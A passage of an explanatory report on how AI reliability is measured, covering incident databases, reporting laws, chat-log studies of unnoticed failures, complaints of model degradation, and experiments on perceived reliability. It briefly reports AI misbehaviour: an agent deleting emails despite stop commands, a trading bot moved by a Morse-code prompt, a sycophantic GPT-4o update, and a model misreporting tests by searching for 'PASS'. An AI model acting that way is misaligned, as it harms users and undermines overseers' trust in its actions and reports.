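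The researchers also assumed that every other chatbot had the same problems as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period, so this assumption mattered more each month. If the other chatbots had instead kept a 60% failure rate throughout, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, and December 2025 would have about 100,000 harmful responses a week instead of 29,000. The rate would still have fallen, but most of the late drop in total harm would disappear.

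Companion chatbots such as Character.AI are a particular worry because they are popular with teenagers and their makers design them to agree with users. They have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so an average across all chatbots could improve while the most vulnerable users saw no benefit.

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "Mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. To show how confident they are, they ran many simulations in which each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5.

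| Verdict | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | More exposure, less harm per exposure | 58.6% |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain or too flat to call | 31.6% |
| Escalating | More harm per exposure, with exposure growing or steady | 9.8% |

These probabilities are rough because the researchers chose the two error margins by judgement. A direct calculation with the same margins gives about 82% for Mitigating, so the published figure seems to include an extra allowance for uncertainty. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that OpenAI's tests are a poor guide to real conversations.

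The databases also provide less independent support than they appear to. Mengesha and colleagues note that AIID's lower limit on harm moves in the same direction as their estimate, rising from 2 cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. But almost all of that increase comes from two entries, one of them based on news coverage of OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts. The figures in that statement also went into the estimate that the database seemed to confirm.

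### Incidents compared with use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar comparison for advanced AI as a whole. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance firm that led the paper, hoped to find a measure like road deaths per mile driven, so it built one index of incidents and one of use.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative AI incidents in AIID | Gemini's monthly users |
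| Content complaints, moderation actions and child-safety reports at OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| Banned accounts and child-safety reports at Anthropic | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Tokens that AI models process |
| | Business spending on access to AI models (counted twice) |

AIUC divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level (3.77 ÷ 19.26).

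The result does not depend on any one series. Leaving out each in turn gives a ratio between 11% and 31%, and 35 of the 36 ways to leave out two still show a clear fall. The exception is dropping both AIID and the lawsuits, which leaves only the companies' own disclosures. The incident index then reaches 145.8, but mainly because the companies published so little for 2023.

These checks show that the choice of series matters little, but they cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. If the chance that a failure became public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen just as far even if the failure rate had not changed. AIUC itself suspects that underreporting to AIID has grown. The database also depends on human editors, who would have needed to process about 19 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023 to keep up with the growth in use.

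The incident series also measure different things. A banned account may mean that Anthropic stopped someone from causing harm, and better detection leads to more bans. A copyright lawsuit has no bearing on whether a chatbot answers correctly. Token counts can also grow without people asking more questions, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer.

One comparison in the paper uses figures from a single company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12%. AIID incidents divided by business spending fell by 91% over two years, or about 70% a year. Neither ratio measures reliability directly, and the two differ so much that the exact size of the drop means little.

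The index is good evidence that public incidents have grown much more slowly than use, but weaker evidence that AI systems have become more reliable. Controlled tests can show that more directly.

### Where the databases are most useful

A database can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. AIID's entries for mid-2026 include an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop, and a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in tokens after someone sent a prompt in Morse code. One well-documented case is enough to justify a new test, which can then measure how often the failure happens.

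Databases also show how bad failures can get. The insurance paper contrasts a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025 and 2026. Insurers need to know about the worst cases even if they are extremely rare. But the worst known case tends to become more severe as use grows, even if each use is no riskier, just as the tallest person in a city is likely to be taller than the tallest in a village.

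The number of recorded cases also sets a lower limit on the total. If a database has six genuine and distinct cases of a harm, at least six have happened. This reasoning is safe for individual cases that someone has checked, but less safe for the OECD monitor's raw count, which contains duplicates and general stories. However, Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so widespread that even an inflated count is probably below the true number for most harms.

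### Reporting laws

Laws that require companies to report incidents could remove some of the filters. Mengesha and colleagues found only three such laws for AI as of May 2026, and New York's had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
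| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of leading AI developers | Similar events | State authorities |

None of these laws is likely to produce a public failure rate. The EU does not require its authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive, and Allmendinger and colleagues confirmed in November 2026 that providers of high-risk systems report to authorities and not to the public. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms. California's law provides for a yearly report to the legislature, starting in 2027, with anonymised, combined information. But the report will cover only rare and extreme events at a few companies, so it will reveal almost nothing about everyday reliability.

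Governments may impose more reporting duties. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government website, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that would require companies to report AI incidents quickly. If the new rules cover more companies and less severe failures, they will raise incident counts even if AI systems fail no more often, and comparisons with earlier years will have to account for the change in the law.

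Even a complete public count of failures would not give a failure rate without a figure for how much the systems are used. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful models to monitor their products after release, which could give those companies both numbers. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules do not specify how companies should analyse the data, so even if companies chose to publish their rates, the rates might not be comparable.

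Mandatory public disclosure doesn't necessarily help either. US securities law requires listed companies to describe material risks to investors, and the share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as one rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Few of them describe actual failures. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings from before and after, and only 1% led to a revision that referred to the incident. In half of the cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk.

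Insurers may be better placed than regulators to calculate a failure rate. The insurance paper proposes that they pool incident data from their policyholders and work with AI companies to track how much those policyholders use AI. Insurers could then compare failures with use for the same customers. However, the rates would cover only insured businesses, and the insurers would have to agree to publish them.

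## User complaints and records of real use

Someone has to notice a failure before it can appear in a newspaper or a database. Chat logs can show how often users notice failures, because they include the conversations that nobody complained about.

### Failures that users don't flag

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and in return let researchers release their conversations without identifying details. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They left out explicit conversations, attempts to break the model's safety rules and immediate refusals.

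Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. Checking a single conversation can take a person hours of research, so they used AI models instead. Three models tagged every turn for 50 signals in the AI's behaviour and 13 in the user's, such as frustration or positive feedback. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, then read a short summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown it.

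| Outcome | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |

About 63% of the conversations failed, and only one in five of those failures included an overt sign of trouble. Of the conversations without such a sign, 57% had failed, so a company that assumed they had gone well would have been wrong more often than not.

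The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. Satisfied users also leave without a word, so this label means little unless Opus was right that the answer was bad. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to something other than what the user wanted, and the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a confident wrong answer. Each of these three types was more common than all the visible failures combined. Users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to think less of ChatGPT, as those who leave in frustration probably do.

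Visible failures were especially associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof point out that programmers can often check an answer and tend to say so when it is wrong. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing. Complaints therefore over-represent faults in code, and most well-documented waves of complaints since 2025 concern coding tools.

The 79% figure is high partly because 63% of WildChat conversations consist of one user message and one answer, which leaves no opportunity to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures dropped to 50%, which is a better estimate of how often people stay silent when they have a chance to object.

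The labels are also less certain than they look. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of decisions in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but both read the same summaries. When each model read the conversations directly, they agreed on whether and how a conversation had failed only 86% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Two AI models can also agree with each other when a person would disagree with both.

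To find out whether newer models fail in the same ways, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Sonnet never drifted off topic, whereas the original models had done so 74 times, but it gave people more than they had asked for in 28% of its answers, up from 17%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, and the three main types were still the most common. Potts and Sudhof therefore expect these types to last as models improve, though they say that settling the question would require a continuing supply of new conversations.

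The test supports the claim that failures have become rarer better than it supports the claim that they remain invisible. The users who had asked the questions were never shown the new answers, so they could not have objected to them.

The size of the drop is uncertain too. Potts and Sudhof relied on Opus to find faults in the 2023 answers because it was far more capable than the models that wrote them. It had no such advantage over GPT-5.4 or itself, and it will miss errors in its own answers that come from false information it has learned. The starting figure of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main study's overall failure rate of 63%. If 41.7% of single-message conversations failed, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed too. The smaller sample may have been unusual, or the labelling may have differed.

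### Error rates from company traffic

AI companies have records of far more conversations than WildChat contains, but publish few error rates from them. One exception is OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI, the main GPT-5 model succeeded GPT-4o, and the version that reasons before answering succeeded o3.

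| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of answers with a major error fell by 44% for the main model and 78% for the reasoning model. Part of the main model's gain came from fewer claims per answer, about 6.5 on average, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o.

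Later figures aren't comparable with this series. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports the results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2. An AI grader with web access checked the answers. In these results, 1.1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were wrong, down from 4.5% in the earlier figures, but 7.3% of its answers had a major error, up from 4.8%. Since the model was supposedly the same, OpenAI must have changed the conversations, the grading or the definitions. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's testing, OpenAI says that its comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models and may vary slightly, but the differences here are much larger than that.

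Comparisons within the newer test are more reliable. GPT-5.1 thinking did worse than GPT-5 thinking, with major errors in 8.8% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 thinking did better than both, with 5.8%. OpenAI could truthfully advertise GPT-5.2 thinking as giving 34% fewer answers with major errors than GPT-5.1 thinking, or 21% fewer than GPT-5 thinking.

These rates also cover only one kind of failure. A grader that looks for false claims will pass an answer with a silent mismatch if every statement in it is true. And readers often can't tell how a company got its numbers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always explain its evaluations properly.

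Some companies publish how much errors have fallen but not how common they still are. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. According to AgentFred AI, it also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

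Flagged conversations can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question wrong 20% of the time, at random, and users flag only the wrong answers. If the company asks the same model those questions again, it will get about 80% right without having improved. A company can avoid this by having both the old and new models answer the flagged questions again, but even then it will learn only about errors that users noticed.

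### Complaints that a model has got worse

People often praise a new model for a week or two and then complain that it has gotten worse. They tend to suspect the company of cutting costs, for example by making the model reason less or quietly replacing it with a cheaper one.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and UC Berkeley, published a well-known test of this complaint in July 2023. They gave GPT-4 the same prompts in March and June. According to the blog of Nanonets, an AI company, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

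Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability. Slightly different prompts restored the old performance. For instance, code that is as good as before no longer runs if the model starts putting explanatory text around it. A model that used to work through a calculation but now answers at once may need an instruction to show its steps.

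Both sides had a point, because GPT-4 could apparently still do the tasks but gave worse results to people who kept using their old prompts. Zou warned that such a sudden change can break software that depends on the model. In such a case, the model is as capable as before but less reliable, at least until users rewrite their prompts.

### One model tested for a month

Chen and colleagues compared two dates three months apart. LiveNerf, an open-source project, tests one model with the same questions every day. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes the project's first results. Measurements began about two and a half days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

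NinjaHawk, the blogger who runs the project, started with 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks and had Opus answer each four times. Opus was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that Opus got right only some of the time.

A small decline in performance lowers the success rate most on such borderline questions. If a fault cut the odds of a right answer by a fifth, Opus's success rate would drop by a quarter of a percentage point on a question it normally gets right 99% of the time, but by 5.5 points on one it gets right 58% of the time.

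| Window | Accuracy | Change from baseline | Median output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points | 594 |

The standard error of each change, a measure of how much it varies by chance, was 1.8 points. By the usual 95% standard, a measured change has to exceed 1.96 × 1.8, or about 3.5 points, to count as real. But if the true drop were 3.5 points, chance would push the measured drop below that threshold half the time. The true drop would have to be about 2.8 × 1.8, or 5 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. NinjaHawk, who had chosen a stricter 99% standard in advance, puts the smallest detectable change at about 6.6 points.

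Neither window came close. The result for the third ten days is still compatible with anything from a 5-point drop to a 2-point rise. That range is less wide than it sounds, because small changes look large on these questions. If Opus lost 5 points on these 78 questions and nothing on the others, its accuracy on all 2,336 would fall by less than 0.2 points.

NinjaHawk also reduced Opus's reasoning effort on purpose to check whether the test could detect the change. Going from high to medium effort lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9, but cut output length by 26%. Low effort cut output length by 62%. Output length is therefore a better sign of reduced reasoning than accuracy, and it stayed within about 3% of the baseline during the month. This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic had quietly turned down the effort on these questions.

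Replacing the model was harder to detect. When NinjaHawk substituted the older Opus 5, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, but the standard error was 6.3, so the scores could not reliably distinguish the two models. The daily test has more data than this trial, but NinjaHawk has not shown that it has enough to detect such a replacement.

Choosing questions with mixed results also tends to pick out bad questions, because a model that knows its subject will look inconsistent if two answers are defensible. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions and found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Removing them halfway through would have changed the test, so NinjaHawk left them in and documented the problem. But a model can get worse without losing points on a question whose official answer is wrong, so the panel is less sensitive than its size suggests.

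The panel's questions are short and have definite answers, so it can't show whether Opus has become worse at long conversations or at working through a large program. It also uses one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with fixed settings, so that the daily scores are comparable. But people who install updates may be using a product that the panel doesn't test.

### Complaints that were right

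On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' response and released the update.

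The trial was a poor safeguard because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable. The trial counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to flatter would have done well there too. The problem became apparent only when the public used the model on a much larger scale.

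Anthropic's tests failed for different reasons a few months later. In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude had got worse. Such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as the programmer and blogger Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observes, but this time they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three faults in the systems that run the models:

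- From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- From the same date, a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs to run on a chip, sometimes made a model overlook the most likely next word.

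Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine change Anthropic made that day to how it spread requests across its servers.

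The first fault also affected users very unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one programmer could have had repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. A panel like LiveNerf's would have had little chance of detecting the fault in its early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. Even if every misrouted question had produced a wrong answer, the panel's score would have fallen by only about half a point.

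Many of the people who complained early that Claude had become stupid may have been right that it had got worse, but were reacting to failures that would have happened anyway. Suppose that Claude normally failed on 10% of requests and that a misdirected request always failed. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misdirected, the fault would have caused only about 7% of all failures. In the worst hour, at the end of the month, it would have caused about 59%, so the same complaint would have been mostly accurate by then.

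*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on OpenAI's investigation of a wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Staff checked each version of the software and compared different types of hardware, and found several small faults but no single large one. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

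OpenAI also found that people had started to use Codex differently. They had connected it to more outside tools, and more of their sessions were long enough for the software to replace the earlier conversation with a summary. Accuracy fell each time this happened. Users could well have been getting worse results than in their first week even if the model had not declined.

The best-documented case of 2026 involved Claude Code. Users began complaining in early March, some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes.

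| Change | In effect | Result | Why Anthropic didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| After an hour's break, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
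| New instructions limited the length of the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The first tests showed no loss, but a broader set later included one with a 3% drop |

The first change was deliberate. Anthropic had announced it inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Their complaint was partly a disagreement with the company about how much quality to give up for speed, though they were right that the product they were using had got worse.

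None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so researchers who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed Claude Code users' complaints. LiveNerf would probably have missed all three as well, because its questions don't involve returning to an old session and its version and settings stay fixed. Even Anthropic's staff often used a different version from the public one. The company has promised to have more of them use the public version and to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly.

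### When a wave of complaints is good evidence

Use of an established product rarely doubles overnight, so a sudden jump in complaints usually means either the failure rate or users' willingness to report problems has changed. A popular post can make thousands of people mention failures they would otherwise have ignored. If users' saved sessions show that the trouble began before the post appeared, publicity is a less likely explanation.

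Specific complaints are much better evidence of a fault than general ones. In an invented example, a model develops a fault in one week out of ten. General complaints appear in 60% of weeks with a fault and 20% of normal weeks, so they imply only a 25% chance of a fault. Reports of one unusual symptom, such as Thai characters in English answers, appear in 40% of weeks with a fault but just 1% of normal weeks, so they raise the chance to about 82%. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples posted by users allowed it to find the 2026 faults.

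A wave of complaints is also more convincing if it stays within one product or platform, because users elsewhere then serve as a comparison. It is even more convincing if the complaints stop after the company reverses a change, as long as the company hasn't announced the reversal before they stop.

Complaints made right after a launch are weaker evidence. The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) collected comments from the forum Hacker News on 1 and 2 September 2026, just as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Nobody could have used the new model for more than two days. Users called it "absolutely horrendous" and complained about prices, usage limits and missing features. The site exists to document AI's downsides, so it had reason to select the harshest comments, though it acknowledges that other users defended the models. The most useful comment described a failure that another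 programmer could try to reproduce, in which an Opus model ran a set of software tests, searched the results for the word "PASS" and overlooked the tests that had failed.

The confirmed cases also make complaints look more trustworthy than they are, because companies that investigate complaints and find no fault seldom publish a report. Nobody knows how many waves of complaints had no cause beyond chance and changing expectations.

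Users who save their prompts can rerun them to check whether a model has declined. Suppose a task used to fail one time in ten, and a user who suspects a decline runs it five more times and sees at least three failures. If the model hadn't changed, the chance of this result would be less than 1%, so the user has good reason to suspect a real decline. But if a thousand users ran the same check on an unchanged model, eight or nine would get this result by luck, and those users would be the most likely to post about it.

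## Surveys and experiments on perceived reliability

People's earlier beliefs about a model's reliability partly determine whether a few bad answers make them suspect it has got worse. Some researchers have measured these beliefs by asking people to estimate how well an AI system will do, or has done, and comparing the estimates with the results.

### Judging one answer at a time

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers and explanations. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

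The researchers also had the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. They compared this probability with participants' confidence on discrimination, or how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
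| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did little better than guessing (0.5). The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations didn't convey it.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This result is less secure, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who knew GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary questions of this kind would probably still have looked overconfident.

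In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanations were. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words, while the long ones typically had 64 to 115 words. People gave higher probabilities to answers that sounded sure, which is justified if the wording is informative. They also gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations, even though the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A company could therefore make its chatbot seem more reliable just by having it write longer explanations.

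Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and made them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but it did not help them answer the questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

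This remedy also depends on how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average discrimination of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In its example of such imperfect discrimination, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

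Flattery can raise trust too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues gave people advice about personal conflicts from either a sycophantic model or one less inclined to agree with them. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

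Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a correct answer, so the experiments can't show that the sycophantic model was less accurate. But they show that people can rate advice more highly even when it leaves out something important. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update was misleading in the same way.

### Generalising from one answer to others

People who see a chatbot get one question wrong have to decide what this implies about its answers to other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates.

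For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. A small language model that the researchers trained on the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. When a model answered an easy question about colours correctly, people became only slightly more confident that it could answer a hard one about chemistry, while failure on the easy question lowered their confidence by more.

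That way of judging makes more sense for people than for language models, whose abilities are more uneven. Llama-2, an older model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic problem. A model's failure on an easy task is therefore weaker evidence about harder tasks than people tend to assume.

Still, it can be rational to react more strongly to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. Their expected accuracy for it is 75%. One right answer should raise that to 78%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 66%. The drop is three times as large as the rise, but right answers should be three times as common, so the two balance out over time.

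Someone who learns about the chatbot from the news hears about its failures without the ordinary successes that would balance them out. A reader who treated three failure reports as three random answers would put the chance that this is the good chatbot at less than 2%. But even a good chatbot would produce plenty of failures to report, so the reports should hardly change the reader's estimate.

Vafa and colleagues also used their predictions to compare eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When the researchers assumed that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind much weaker models such as Alpaca, which scored 0.392. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

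The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% setting, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how doubtful people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. The difference is tiny and comes from 500 pairs of questions, on which GPT-4 probably gave fewer wrong answers than the others. Because the score is an average, making fewer mistakes also does not improve GPT-4's score.

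Vafa and colleagues note that people may generalise differently as they get to know these systems, and recommend collecting such judgements repeatedly. Their participants judged unnamed models in 2024 or earlier, so the 46% and 32% may not apply to people who have since used chatbots every day for two years.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Answering a quiz is very different from using AI at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers. They had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and they listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5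 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimated effect of AI on completion time | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. They could not directly notice the mistake because nobody did the same task both ways.

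The trial measured speed, which depends only partly on reliability, since an assistant that produces correct code slowly could also delay a developer. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), and it applies to experts working on large projects they knew well. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers' belief was wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

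A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18% for ten developers from the original study (interval from −38% to +9%) and by 4% for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

The true speedup was probably larger than METR measured. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data, using some assumptions that deliberately favoured high values, and estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

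The claim that AI slows experienced developers down is therefore out of date. The finding that they misjudge its effect may well still hold, since the new results cover only how long they took. If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would now be about right, even if they had become no better at judging its effect.

Other workers' estimates have become much more optimistic. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast. That would cut the time a task takes by 67%, far more than the second trial found. However, the two figures come from different people and periods, and respondents may have been thinking of tasks they would never have attempted without AI. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4-fold and twofold.

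METR has some evidence that these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents with the most extreme answers, and concluded that both had overstated how much more valuable their work had become.

### Why perception might lag behind improvement

The developers in METR's first trial were too optimistic, but two findings from psychology suggest how people could remain too pessimistic as systems improve.

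In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

The danger with generative AI is that people give up on it and miss the improvement. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2023 because it couldn't count letters wouldn't discover that newer models can unless they had a reason to try again.

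Vafa and colleagues' survey partly tests algorithm aversion toward language models, because it shows that people revise their beliefs more often after errors. But participants did not compare the model with a human who made similar mistakes, or decide whether to keep using it. More software developers started using AI tools in the years when developers' trust in those tools fell, which does not fit the strong form of algorithm aversion.

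The other mechanism is that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became less common, participants began to call some purple ones blue. Similar experiments with threatening faces and unethical research proposals gave the same result.

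The same effect could completely hide an improvement in chatbots. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are seriously wrong, another 10% are slightly imprecise, and users count only the serious errors as failures. In a later version, 2% are seriously wrong and 8% are slightly imprecise, but users now count both. They would see a 10% failure rate for both versions, although serious errors had fallen by 80%.

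This effect appears to be untested with generative AI. Researchers could easily test it by showing participants a series of chatbot answers in which serious errors become steadily rarer, then checking whether participants begin to call minor imprecision a hallucination. That shift might not be a mistake, since people who rely on a chatbot for more important work have good reason to apply a stricter standard.

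### Trust among software developers

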